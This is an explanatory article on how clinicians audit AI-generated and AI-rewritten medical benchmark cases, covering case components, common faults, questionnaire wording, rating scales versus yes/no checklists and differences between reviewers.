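# How clinicians verify generated and simulated medical cases: questionnaires, reviewer panels and audit standards

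## What is reviewed, by whom and for what purpose

Researchers test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on medical benchmarks. A medical benchmark is a set of patient cases, each with an answer that counts as correct. The model reads a case, or questions a simulated patient about it, and then gives a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment plan. Its grade depends on how often its answers match the listed ones. Many older benchmarks took both cases and answers from medical licensing exams. Increasingly, language models write the cases, rewrite real ones or supply the answers.

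The reasons are mostly practical. Privacy rules keep hospital records out of open datasets, and expert time is scarce. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that a physician may have to work through a patient's chart to produce a single answer, so datasets labelled entirely by physicians tend to stay small. But when AI systems help build the tests used to evaluate AI systems, a mistake in a case affects every score that depends on it. Developers also reuse benchmark answers as rewards in training, where a wrong answer rewards the model for making an error.

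The usual safeguard is a clinician audit, a planned review in which clinicians check whether the cases and their answers are correct. They generally check only a sample.

### The parts of a case

The case record consists of the patient description, findings, diagnosis and treatment for one benchmark case. The reference answer is the diagnosis, score or plan that the benchmark counts as correct for that case. The rationale is the stated reasoning from the findings to the diagnosis. The treatment course is the sequence of treatments that the patient received or should receive. The separation of diagnosis, rationale and treatment follows *AI Hospital* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated clinic in which a language model plays the doctor.

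This invented example shows the parts of a clinical case. A 71-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with four days of fever, a cough with yellow sputum and a sharp pain on the right side of her chest when she breathes in. Years ago amoxicillin, a penicillin, made her face swell and her blood pressure collapse. She is alert. Her temperature is 38.9 °C, pulse 104 beats a minute, respiratory rate 24 breaths a minute, blood pressure 128/74 mmHg and oxygen saturation 90% without extra oxygen. The doctor hears crackles at the base of the right lung. Her blood urea is 8.2 mmol/L, and a chest X-ray shows a dense patch in the right lower lobe.

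| Part | Sound version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Description and findings | The X-ray patch is on the right, like the pain and the crackles | The X-ray patch is on the left |
| Reference answer | Community-acquired pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), which no finding confirms |
| Rationale | Fever, sputum, crackles and the X-ray patch together point to pneumonia | "Her normal oxygen saturation rules out a clot": her saturation is low, and a normal one would not rule out a clot |
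| Treatment course | Oxygen, then levofloxacin by drip and later as tablets | Oxygen, then amoxicillin |

Some of these faults are harder to catch than others. A careful reader without medical training could spot the X-ray on the wrong side. The amoxicillin looks like standard treatment for pneumonia until the reviewer connects it with the allergy several lines earlier. The bad rationale accompanies a correct diagnosis, so a reviewer who checks only the diagnosis will miss it. That combination is common enough in model output to worry about. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu et al., 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis for wrong reasons in up to a third of clinical scenarios.

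### Four kinds of material

Where to look for faults depends on which parts of a case come from a real patient and which from a model.

Some benchmarks reuse real records in a simulation. Fan and colleagues took Chinese medical records from a website, had physicians screen them, and kept 506. One model plays the patient and is given the symptoms and history, while another plays the examiner and is given the test results. The model under test plays the doctor and starts with none of this information. The first source of error is the record itself. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) points out that a chart contains only what somebody documented, with missing notes, mistakes and inconsistent coding, so when a model fails, it is hard to tell whether the cause is poor reasoning or a poor record.

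The simulation then adds its own material. In AI Hospital, GPT-4 makes up the patient's background and personality and writes the opening complaint. If the record has no result for a test, the examiner reports no abnormalities. Suppose the model playing doctor orders an arterial blood gas, a direct measurement of oxygen in the blood, for the woman with pneumonia. Her record has none, so the examiner reports a normal result even though her oxygen saturation is 90%. A clinician who audits only the written record will not see this false finding. Fan and colleagues separately checked the conversations for 50 records and found that at least 98% of the patient's answers were true to the record, but comparison with the record cannot verify the result of a test it does not contain. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) takes a more cautious approach in its benchmark, PhysAssistBench, by planning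 scenarios from real records and dropping any case that the records cannot support.

In other benchmarks, a language model rewrites the real record. Wu and colleagues began with 98,994 published case reports, articles in which doctors describe an instructive patient. A model converted the suitable ones into a presentation, a numbered list of reasons and a final diagnosis. It had to end the presentation before the report revealed the diagnosis, usually in the later paragraphs, but after the report had given enough information to solve the case. A second model, from a different company, compared the results with the source articles, and 14,489 cases passed the filters. Four physicians then reviewed 100 of them.

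Rewriting can drop, alter or add facts. If the model leaves out the woman's allergy as a minor detail, amoxicillin becomes a reasonable treatment, and nothing in the new text shows that the allergy is missing. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) used a model to turn tables of hospital data on children with suspected appendicitis into narratives, and compared 31 narratives with the tables on about 20 features each. The narratives got 3.4% of the features wrong, but 17 of the 31 contained at least one error. Which figure matters depends on whether the altered feature affects the answer.

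Adding details can do harm too. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' own accounts of exam cases as clinical prose and added details that such a text "should" contain. Rewriting raised average accuracy among the models able to do it, but each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. Human writers don't produce complete cases at the first attempt either. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians manually reconstructed real questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists. Specialist reviewers then made minor changes to the recommendations or supplied missing details in 61% of cases.

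Fully synthetic records describe no real patient. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws a disease from a database of diseases and symptoms, fetches an encyclopedia passage about it, and has a model write a matching patient case. Park and colleagues build each patient from exam-style questions. In their example, three questions about men aged 52, 58 and 58 become three hospital visits by one 58-year-old. They fix the diagnoses before a model writes the connecting story, so the writing step cannot change the reference answer. The answer can still be wrong, because a language model also extracted the candidate diagnoses and findings from the questions.

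Another problem with starting from the disease is that the generated case may fit diagnoses other than the reference answer. A model asked to write a patient with pneumonia may produce fever, cough and tiredness, which fit influenza just as well. Synthetic records are also tidier than real ones. Tang and colleagues consider the absence of missing or ambiguous information an advantage for controlled testing, though they call real cases the gold standard. Park and colleagues list the lack of gaps, contradictions and documentation errors among their benchmark's limitations.

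Fluent generated cases can also contain medical errors. *Almost Clinical* (Sharoff, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that synthetic mental-health records were coherent and used correct terminology, but were too unspecific and sometimes inaccurate about medication and diagnostic procedures. Automated checks do not remove the need for a clinician. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians reviewed 110 generated dilemmas that had already come through an automated pipeline. They rejected 60, edited 24 and accepted the other 26 as written. Some of the edits rebalanced the choices or relabelled the values at stake, so these figures do not give a rate of medical error, but they do show how limited the pipeline was without physician review.

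In the last kind of material, the patient narrative is real and a model produces the reference answer. Questions in MedCalc-Bench, the benchmark that Ye and colleagues re-examined, require calculating medical scores from de-identified patient notes. GPT-3.5 matched notes to score questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from each note, and short programs added them up. Ye and colleagues found faults at every step. GPT-4 recorded an albumin level that no living patient could have, apparently because it used the value for hemoglobin, a different blood protein. One program counted the same feature twice in a coma score. One question asked for a correction meant for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

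The woman with pneumonia illustrates these points. CURB-65, a severity score for pneumonia, gives one point each for new confusion, urea above 7 mmol/L, a respiratory rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure, and age 65 or over. She scores 2. A model that extracts her pulse of 104 as her respiratory rate would give her a 3, as would a program that sets the respiratory threshold at 20. If her note had no urea value, the correct reference answer would be that the score can't be computed. In each case the narrative is flawless, so a reviewer who reads only the narrative would not find the fault.

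### Auditing a case and grading an answer

An audit checks whether the case record and its reference answer are correct, while grading checks whether a model's response matches them. The two can look alike because both may involve a doctor filling in a form. AI Hospital includes both. GPT-4, in the role of chief physician, grades the doctor model's report by comparing it with the medical record and giving each of five parts a mark from 1 to 4. Human doctors audited a sample of the records by judging the diagnosis, rationale and treatment.

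Graders treat the record as true. If the woman's reference treatment is amoxicillin, a model that accounts for her allergy and chooses levofloxacin loses marks, even when the grader is careful. The same problem arises when benchmarks score rationales. Wu and colleagues measure "reasoning recall", the fraction of the listed reasons that a model also gives, averaged over all cases. If one of the three reasons listed for the pneumonia is the false claim about oxygen saturation, a model must repeat that claim to score 100% on the case, because giving only the two true reasons scores 67%.

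Errors in the answer key can therefore raise or lower scores. When Ye and colleagues graded the same outputs from four leading models against MedCalc-Bench's original and corrected answers, all four models scored lower against the original ones. A grader can also mark a correct answer wrong even when every record is correct, and an audit of the records will not detect this. Neither auditing the records nor checking the grader establishes a benchmark's construct validity, which is how well its score measures the ability its makers say it measures.

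### Who reviews, and how

No census of case audits exists, but two scoping reviews, which map the literature on a subject without grading its quality, cover related work. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) covers 71 studies in which people rated the health answers of language models. Panels had five or fewer members in 47 studies, including 22 with only one or two. In 51 studies, the whole panel consisted of clinicians from a single specialty. Five-point scales were the most common format, used in 24 studies. Researchers wrote their own rubric in 23 studies, and only two studies relied solely on a validated instrument. Studies also used the same terms differently. "Usefulness", for example, could mean relevance, completeness or clarity, and five studies did not define their criteria. The limitation that studies reported most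 often was the subjectivity of the raters.

This applies only partly to case audits. Yang and colleagues looked at ratings of answers and excluded studies whose main aim was to select, optimise or develop models, which probably ruled out many papers that introduce a benchmark. Small panels and undefined criteria are still reasonable to expect in case audits, because benchmark makers recruit from the same small pool of busy clinicians and are as tempted to write their own forms. The criteria themselves apply less well. Clarity to patients matters for a chatbot's advice but hardly at all for an answer key. Reviewers of cases must also check whether the findings contradict one another and whether they suffice for the diagnosis, which raters of answers need not do. An average rating of 3.9 out of 5 also does not show how many cases are wrong.

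The other review is closer to the subject because it deals with the cases themselves. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) covers 72 studies of teaching cases, exam questions and simulation scenarios written by language models. Experts reviewed the material in 56 of them, and in 42 the panel had ten members or fewer. Ten studies had no formal evaluation. Those that did often evaluated few cases; 22 studies assessed ten or fewer, and only 11 assessed more than a hundred.

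Experts often found the cases plausible, clearly written and clinically accurate, especially for common conditions. The same studies also report invented facts, inconsistent diagnoses, unsuitable investigations, drug errors, incomplete histories and wording that hints at the answer. In one study, students' satisfaction did not correspond to the experts' judgment of accuracy and safety, and Zouakia and colleagues suggest that a realistic story may hide a case's mistakes. A teacher can correct a flawed case in class, but a benchmark gives it to every model uncorrected. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and only two used the GPT-5 family, so the error rates are a poor guide to what current models would produce.

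One of the 72 studies had an unusually large panel. Takahashi (2024), in *Educational Utility of Clinical Vignettes Generated in Japanese by ChatGPT-4*, asked 71 physicians in general medicine to judge 18 cases, each on a common disease. They rated the cases' resemblance to real practice 3.70 out of 5 on average, but answered yes in only 67.9% of 1,278 judgments when asked whether the information was accurate and free of contradictions. Approval ranged from 44% for the urinary stones case to 90% for the schizophrenia case. In their comments, the physicians pointed out an obstetric history in a male patient, an anti-anxiety drug as the only treatment for a patient who was clearly hearing voices, and iron tablets given after a check-up that found "no abnormalities".

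## Yes/no questions on diagnosis, rationale and treatment

Takahashi asked physicians one yes/no question about the accuracy of a whole case, so only their comments showed where the faults lay. Asking about each part separately gives more information. AI Hospital, the simulated clinic, is an early example of this approach, from 2024. Its audit is simple enough to trace from the form to the published figure, and a 2026 benchmark still uses some of the same wording.

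### The AI Hospital audit

The 506 cases are records of real patients, so the audit had to check whether the doctors who treated them had reached the right conclusions. Fan and colleagues picked ten hospital departments, drew five records at random from each, and hired doctors from the matching departments to review them. The reviewers came from Jiangsu Provincial People's Hospital and Tongji Medical College and filled in the form on Tencent's online survey platform.

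Fan and colleagues write in the main text that the reviewers labelled the diagnosis, the rationale and the treatment course of each record either "fundamentally correct" or "obviously incorrect". A record counted as correct only if all three parts were fundamentally correct. By that standard, 47 of the 50 records (94%) passed, though such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

The form itself, printed in an appendix, is worded differently and doesn't include the words "fundamentally" or "obviously". Three questions appear below the full text of the record: whether the diagnosis is correct, whether the rationale is correct, and whether the treatment course is reasonable. The answers are "yes" and "no" in the English translation, but "correct" and "wrong" in the Chinese original, even for the question about whether the treatment is reasonable.

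This matters for records with small faults. A reviewer who takes "correct" to mean "fundamentally correct" will pass a diagnosis that is right but imprecise, while one who takes it literally may not. Fan and colleagues may have explained the threshold to the doctors separately. If they didn't, each doctor chose their own, and the 94% combines judgments made by different standards. Doctors reviewed records from their own departments, so a strict surgeon and a lenient pediatrician would also make surgical records look worse than pediatric ones of the same quality.

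The appendix includes one record with the form attached, which shows how much the three questions leave to the reviewer's judgment. A 28-year-old woman's periods did not return after an abortion and a second procedure to remove leftover tissue, and she had had monthly abdominal pain for four months. The diagnosis was scar tissue in the cervix and womb, plus a polyp in the womb lining. Surgeons cut the scar tissue and removed the polyp, and her periods came back.

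The rationale explains the scar tissue well, citing two procedures inside the womb, monthly pain without bleeding, and fluid on the ultrasound. It gives no reason for the polyp, which the surgeons discovered during the operation and a laboratory then confirmed. It also cites pain when the examiner moved the cervix, but the examination notes don't mention any. To judge whether the rationale is correct, a reviewer has to decide whether it's enough that the main reasons are true, whether the reasons must cover both diagnoses, and whether every reason must appear in the record. The form gives no guidance on this. It also has no question about the findings themselves, so a reviewer who noticed that the womb tilts backward in the ultrasound report and forward in the examination notes would have nowhere to report it.

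Whether the tilt is backward or forward doesn't affect the diagnosis. The polyp is a bigger problem, because the examiner, the model that supplies test results, has the test reports but not the treatment course. If the doctor model sensibly orders a hysteroscopy, a camera examination that would show the polyp, the examiner would presumably report no abnormalities, because that result is in the treatment course. The reference answer then includes a diagnosis that the doctor model cannot reach, even though a reviewer could truthfully mark all three parts of the record as correct.

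### Treatments that are acceptable but second-best

The two labels cause a different problem for treatment, because many treatments are neither fundamentally correct nor obviously incorrect. In the sound record, the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy receives oxygen and levofloxacin. The hospital could instead have given her oxygen and doxycycline tablets. Doxycycline is safe with her allergy and works against most of the bacteria that commonly cause pneumonia. Some guidelines accept it for pneumonia of her severity, but many doctors would want a stronger drug for someone whose oxygen saturation is 90%.

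Most reviewers would probably pass the hospital's use of doxycycline, since it isn't obviously incorrect, and that seems a fair judgment of the hospital. But the benchmark then uses doxycycline as the reference answer, so a model that recommends levofloxacin, which many doctors would prefer, loses marks. A reference answer has to meet a higher standard than acceptable care, because graders treat departures from it as errors.

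Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring of treatment plans ignores feasible alternatives and may underestimate the models. Consistent with this, every model they tested scored lower on treatment than on diagnosis or rationale. Even when given all of the symptoms and test results, GPT-4 scored 53 out of 100 for treatment, compared with 59 for diagnosis and 67 for rationale. But treatment may also be harder, so the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from acceptable plans that the grader marked down.

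A strict reviewer who marked doxycycline "wrong" would cause a different problem, because the audit would count this record as a failure alongside the one in which a doctor gives the patient amoxicillin despite her allergy.

An intermediate answer would help. Fan and colleagues used one elsewhere in the same project, when people checking whether a model's final report matched its conversation with the patient could choose a match, a slight mismatch or a clear mismatch. For a case audit, though, benchmark makers also need to decide what to do with the intermediate cases. Discarding them leaves a cleaner answer key but removes many of the decisions on which competent doctors differ, so a high score on the remaining cases is weak evidence of skill at such decisions. Benchmark makers could instead keep the cases and accept more than one answer. The answer key in *First, do NOHARM* marks some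 options as acceptable alternatives. With a key like that, levofloxacin and doxycycline could both earn credit, and amoxicillin would still be an error.

### How one "no" fails a record

Under the all-parts rule, records pass less often than their individual parts do. If each of the three parts is sound 98% of the time, and faults occur independently, 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94%, of records have no fault. The AI Hospital result is compatible with faults in only 2% of parts.

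Assuming independence is convenient but probably wrong. If the diagnosis is wrong, the reasons given for it are usually wrong too, and often so is the treatment. Even without that assumption, we can work out a range. Three records failed, each with between one and three faulty parts, so the reviewers rejected between three and nine of the 150 parts and accepted between 94% and 98%. Fan and colleagues report only the combined figure, so we can't tell where in this range the true share lies, or whether the faults were in the diagnoses or the treatments. Reporting three separate pass rates would have added only one line, and would especially help anyone who wants to reuse the records to test diagnosis alone, since a faulty treatment would not affect that test.

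The number of questions also affects the pass rate. If each part passes 98% of the time and faults are independent, 82% of records would pass a form with ten questions and 65% would pass one with 21. A long form can produce a much lower pass rate than a short one on equally good records, so pass rates from different benchmarks are not comparable unless the forms are.

A record fails if reviewers reject any of its three parts, so a small rate of wrongful rejections per part becomes a larger rate per record. If all 506 records were flawless and reviewers wrongly rejected 2% of parts, about 6% of records would fail, leaving an expected pass rate of 94%. The published figure could in principle come from perfect records and slightly overcritical reviewers, or from much worse records and reviewers who missed most of the faults. The second possibility is more worrying for a benchmark, because a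 wrongful rejection at worst removes a good case, while a missed fault stays in the answer key.

### Wording the questions

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses records from general practitioners to test whether a model can question and examine a simulated patient, order tests, and then either treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. Two senior physicians marked each case "pass" or "fail" on several criteria. If the practitioner had treated the patient, the physicians judged whether the evidence was enough to confirm the diagnosis, whether the condition was commonly managed in primary care, whether the diagnosis was correct, and whether the treatment was safe and followed primary care guidelines. If the practitioner had referred the patient, they judged whether the referral was strictly necessary and whether it was to the right specialty.

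The physicians then voted on whether to keep the case, with instructions to keep it if every criterion was "fundamentally correct" and to discard it if any was "obviously incorrect, unsafe, or highly controversial". A case entered the benchmark only if both physicians had passed it on every criterion and voted to keep it, and 2,428 cases did. This applies the all-parts rule to two reviewers at once and uses it to select cases, whereas AI Hospital's reviewers estimated the quality of a collection from a sample. With four criteria and two physicians, a false alarm rate of 2% on each judgement would remove about 15% of flawless cases. That loss is tolerable when there are plenty of cases, because the second physician can catch faults the first may have missed.

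The other benchmark, *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026), is a patient simulator that tests how well models diagnose patients who forget dates, ramble, panic or hide things. A physician and a nurse read 300 simulated conversations to check that the patients, however confused, stayed true to their records. They answered three yes/no questions: whether the patient mentioned a symptom that was not in the record, whether the patient said something medically impossible or contradictory, and whether the patient revealed the diagnosis or other information that only a physician would have. A "yes" to any of these means a fault. Both reviewers judged 93.3% of the conversations free of invented symptoms and other departures from the record. These questions about conversations raise the same issues of wording as questions about case records.

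Several items combine two questions. Chen and colleagues use one item for whether a treatment is safe and follows guidelines. Amoxicillin follows many guidelines for pneumonia but is dangerous for the woman in the example, while doxycycline is safe for her but departs from some guidelines. Both would fail, and the form would not show which requirement each drug had failed. The second VeriSim question covers both impossible statements and contradictions. An impossible statement is a defect in the simulation, but a contradiction may be intentional, because Mansouri and colleagues told some of their patients to mix up the order of events. A "yes" doesn't show which of the two the reviewer found.

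*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to separate such questions. It tests how well models explain a hospital stay to a simulated patient who is about to go home. Physicians gave a sample of the models' statements two independent labels. One recorded whether the patient's discharge note supported the statement, contradicted it or did not address it. The other recorded whether the statement was appropriate, questionable or harmful for this patient. A statement can match the note and still be harmful if the note contains a dangerous instruction. When a model turns a real record into a benchmark case, reviewers likewise face two questions, whether the case matches the record and whether the record was right. If a real doctor prescribed amoxicillin to the woman with the allergy, the rewritten case can match the record and still have a harmful reference answer.

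Each question also needs a threshold for how bad a fault must be to count. In DischargeBench, an automated judge had labelled 35 of the sampled statements harmful, and a majority of the physicians agreed on only 17. In their written comments on the others, physicians had often seen the same flaw as the judge but considered it suboptimal, not dangerous. They disagreed even though the judge and the physicians had the same instructions, with definitions of each label. Reviewers who are asked only whether a case is "correct" will presumably differ more. For a case audit, a usable threshold refers to a consequence, such as "answer no if the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment". Under that threshold, the record with the backward-tilting womb would pass and the one with amoxicillin would fail.

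Some questions don't apply to some cases, and a reviewer who can only answer "yes" or "no" has no accurate way to report this. In a separate check of their simulated patients, Chen and colleagues asked two physicians whether the clinical information in each of the patient's turns agreed with the record. They told the physicians to answer "yes" for greetings and other turns without clinical information. Agreement with the record was 96.9%. Turns marked "yes" by default can't count as errors, so if they made up, say, 40% of the total, the error rate among the remaining turns would have been 5.2%, not 3.1%.

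Jang and colleagues instead had physicians answer "no" when the patient's note did not mention a topic. The physicians used a checklist of 21 topics to record what a model had discussed with the patient. To avoid penalising models for not discussing things that never happened, Jang and colleagues used information extracted from the notes to remove inapplicable questions before scoring. This left 468 of 525 items in the validation with physicians. However, the question on the hospital stay was about procedures, but it was kept for any patient who had received any treatment, including medication, and every patient had. Models therefore lost points for not discussing the procedures of patients who had received only drugs or observation, and cases from surgical fields got the highest scores.

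A "not applicable" box solves part of this. Case audits also need a "cannot judge" box for reviewers who lack the information or expertise to answer. If the woman's note has no urea value, nobody can confirm a pneumonia severity score of 2. A cardiologist may be unsure whether a psychiatric drug dose is reasonable. Without this option, reviewers have to guess, and will probably guess in the case's favor. Auditors should count "cannot judge" answers separately. Under the all-parts rule, a record does not pass if no one could judge one of its parts.

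Reviewers should say why when they reject something. Chen and colleagues required a brief explanation for each discarded case. A reason lets someone else check the objection and see whether the case needs a small repair or should be discarded. It also exposes disagreements over thresholds, as the physicians' comments in DischargeBench did. But requiring a reason makes rejecting a case more work than passing it, so a reviewer with a mild doubt and forty cases left has an incentive to click "pass". One remedy is to require a little evidence for passing a case too, such as the two findings that best support the diagnosis. Naming them takes a few seconds for the pneumonia case, and a reviewer who can't name them has found a problem with the case.

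The direction of the questions matters for a similar reason. People filling in questionnaires tend to agree with what is in front of them, which survey researchers call acquiescence, and tired people tend to tick the same column all the way down. On the AI Hospital form, ticking "correct" throughout produces a perfect record. In VeriSim, "yes" indicates a fault on all three questions, which works against acquiescence, but ticking "no" throughout still marks the conversation as faultless. A form needs some questions where "yes" is the good answer and some where it is the bad one, so that a reviewer who ticks one column contradicts themselves and the auditor can see it. Mixing directions causes some misreadings, but the requirement to give a reason should catch most of them.

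Questions about omissions work well in the reversed direction. "Is the treatment correct?" draws attention to the treatments in the record, which may all be correct even when an essential one is missing. Such omissions may be common. *First, do NOHARM* measured the potential for severe harm in AI recommendations and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The proportion may differ for answer keys, although models now generate many of those too.

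A form that follows these principles could look like this for the woman with pneumonia:

| Question | Answer that signals a fault | Example of a fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Do any of the findings contradict each other? | Yes | The X-ray patch is on the left, the pain and crackles on the right |
| Do the findings support this diagnosis better than any other? | No | The stated diagnosis is pulmonary embolism |
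| Does every fact cited in the rationale appear in the record? | No | The rationale cites a normal oxygen saturation, but hers is 90% |
| Does the rationale contain a medically false step? | Yes | "A normal oxygen saturation rules out a clot" |
| Could any of the treatments seriously harm this patient? | Yes | Amoxicillin, because of her allergy |
| Is an essential treatment missing? | Yes | She receives an antibiotic but no oxygen |
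| Would a different treatment also be acceptable? | Neither | No fault: the reviewer names the alternative, and the answer key accepts it |

Each question would also have a "cannot judge" box and a space for the reason. Under the all-parts rule, the longer form would produce more false alarms. With six questions that can reveal a fault and a 2% false alarm rate on each, reviewers would flag 11% of flawless records. A second reader should therefore check each flagged record before it counts as a failure.

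### Yes/no answers or rating scales

Yang and colleagues found that studies of models' health answers most often use rating scales and rarely use checklists. The main argument for scales is that yes/no answers hide how serious a fault is. Bolton, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA*, which compared four small models. An earlier team at Google had mostly asked physicians whether an answer contained any evidence of a particular kind of error. Bolton and colleagues objected that this question gives an answer with one minor slip the same mark as an answer full of errors.

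They replaced the earlier questions with six five-point scales and described every point on each. On the "error free" scale, 5 means no medical errors, 4 means one, 3 means two, 2 means three, and 1 means four or more. These descriptions clearly improve on a bare "rate from 1 to 5", but this scale counts errors without weighing their severity. If amoxicillin is the only error in the treatment plan for the woman with pneumonia, the plan scores 4 out of 5. The danger would show up only on another scale, for the extent of possible harm, where 2 means severe harm and 1 means death or a life-threatening injury.

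The harm scales also had a weakness, because scores clustered near the top. All four models averaged 4.46 to 4.66 for the extent of harm, 4.61 to 4.79 for its likelihood, and above 4.9 for freedom from bias. The differences between models on these scales were not statistically significant, although the physicians rated one model clearly more complete than the other three. When nearly every mark is a 4 or a 5, a five-point scale works much like a yes/no question, but without a definition of which marks mean "yes".

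Jang and colleagues had the same problem. Two emergency physicians rated conversations from 1 to 5 on four qualities. One gave a 5 for clarity in 42 of 45 conversations and for clinical relevance in 40 of 45. The other tended to rate about one point lower. On the conversations both had rated, their scores for these two qualities matched only 40 to 55% of the time but were within one point of each other 85 to 90% of the time. Their rankings of the conversations were practically unrelated. The two physicians probably didn't really disagree about the conversations, because one used 5 for "good" and the other often used 4.

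In a case audit, this difference in habits would be a serious problem because the pass rate would depend mostly on where the auditor sets the cutoff and who did the rating. If the auditor accepts cases rated 4 or higher, both physicians pass nearly everything. If the auditor requires a 5, the first physician passes about 90% of the cases and the second only about half. A yes/no question with a stated threshold settles the cutoff before the review begins.

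The most direct evidence for yes/no questions comes from *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025), in which researchers at Google split broad rating scales for health answers into many narrow yes/no questions, called Precise Boolean rubrics. Raters agreed more closely on these questions than on the scales, as measured by intraclass correlation. The yes/no scores were also more sensitive to differences in quality. When the researchers gave a model more of a user's health data, which should improve its answers, the average yes/no score rose steadily, while the average scale rating hardly moved.

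The full list of questions was too long for people to complete at reasonable cost, so the team added a filter that keeps only the questions relevant to a given answer. This "adaptive" version took about half as long as the rating scales. Experts chose the relevant questions in one variant, and a Gemini model chose them in another. The model was 77% accurate, and agreement between raters was just as good.

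This method may work less well in a case audit. The raters judged models' answers about metabolic health, not case records. Some of the higher agreement may also come from averaging, because random errors tend to cancel out when a score combines many small answers, but under the all-parts rule a single mistaken "no" fails the record. A filter that is wrong about one question in four may be harmless for an average score, but if it drops the drug safety question from the woman's form, the audit misses the amoxicillin. Metwally and McDuff note that the finer distinctions of a scale are sometimes useful.

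The format may also matter less than whether the reviewer has something to check against. In DischargeBench, physicians using the yes/no checklist reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.69, which looks far better than the unrelated rankings for clarity. But physicians also agreed well on a three-level item. When they graded what the simulated patient had understood as correct, partially correct or incorrect, they reached 0.82 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable. For both items, physicians compared a text with the discharge note, whereas for clarity they had only their own taste to go on.

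Mansouri and colleagues report similar results for VeriSim, with a kappa of 0.91 for the yes/no questions about faithfulness to the record and a correlation of 0.80 for the five-point ratings of clinical usefulness. These are again different statistics. One of the usefulness scales had a further flaw, because its best answer was in the middle. A score of 1 meant that getting information from the patient was too easy, 3 that it was suitably challenging, and 5 that it was unrealistically difficult. An average of 3 could therefore mean that every patient was suitably challenging, or that half were too easy and half unrealistically difficult.

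Case audits contain both factual questions and questions of medical judgment. A reviewer can check the record to see whether the woman's oxygen saturation was normal, but must judge whether pneumonia is the best diagnosis or doxycycline a reasonable drug. Narrower wording will probably improve agreement less on the questions of judgment.

The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, long used in medicine, may be the better tool for such judgments. Experts rate how far the benefits of a medical action outweigh its harms. On the standard nine-point scale, 1 to 3 means inappropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain, and 7 to 9 appropriate. *First, do NOHARM* used a modified version that also incorporates the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. A panel of 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists, judged 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting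 a particular antibiotic, across 100 cases. They gave three ratings per action, or 12,747 in total.

This design handles second-best treatments better than two labels can. Experts might give doxycycline a 6 or 7, levofloxacin an 8 and amoxicillin a 1, without having to decide whether doxycycline is "correct". The method also covers actions missing from the original doctor's plan, so it can reveal omissions.

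The reported agreement is 95.5%, but the definition of agreement is loose. Experts counted as concordant if their ratings of an action spanned no more than two points. On a nine-point scale, ratings of 6, 7 and 8 would qualify, although 6 means "uncertain" and the other two mean "appropriate". Three experts who all rated an action between 7 and 9 would be concordant whatever they chose. Random ratings across the whole scale would meet the definition only 19% of the time, so 95.5% does show that the experts mostly agreed on whether an action was good or bad, but not that they agreed on how good it was. The figure also covers only appropriate and inappropriate actions, which seems to leave out the uncertain ones, where disagreement is most likely.

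The method is also laborious. It took about 127 ratings per case, compared with three answers per record from each reviewer in AI Hospital. Few teams could collect that many ratings for a benchmark with thousands of cases. As a compromise that takes less work, reviewers could answer yes/no questions about every case and rate severity only where they find a fault. This would meet Bolton and colleagues' objection by distinguishing a minor slip from a dangerous prescription, and it would avoid collecting hundreds of 5s for cases with nothing wrong. In the AI Hospital audit, reviewers would have had to rate severity in just three records.

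## Choosing reviewers and deciding what they see

Two clinicians can fill in the same form about the same cases and report very different numbers of faults. Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, tested models on 2,000 real emergency cases. One task was to name the medical specialties that should handle each patient. The hospital data did not record this, so the researchers had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choose a specialty for each final diagnosis and used its choices as the reference answers. Four clinicians reviewed the choices for 400 of the cases, with clinicians 1 and 2 reading the same 200 and clinicians 3 and 4 reading the other 200.

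| Reviewer | Cases | Correct | Partly correct or suboptimal | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | First 200 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Clinician 2 | First 200 | 82% | 9% | 9.15% |
| Clinician 3 | Other 200 | 82% | 17% | 1.02% |
| Clinician 4 | Other 200 | 69% | 30% | 1.02% |

Clinician 2 rejected 9.15% of the answers, while the other three rejected 0.68% on average. Differences between cases don't explain the gap, because clinician 1 read the same cases as clinician 2 and rejected nothing. With clinician 1 as the only reviewer, the study would have reported no errors in the answer key. Gaber and colleagues conclude that clinician 2 was more stringent. They may be right, but clinician 2 may also have been the only one to notice real errors, and the study design can't distinguish between the two explanations.

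How strict a reviewer seems also depends on which label is counted. Clinician 4 rejected very few answers but called only 69% of them "correct", while clinician 3 called 82% of the same answers "correct".

Doctors who correct AI-drafted notes in their daily work differ even more. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The physicians were editing different notes, and habits vary by specialty (the median was 8% in family practice and 34% in otolaryngology), so personal strictness accounts for only part of that range. Results also depend on the standard applied. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked notes by three commercial AI scribes against different standards and found a verified failure in anywhere from 28% to 97% of sampled notes.

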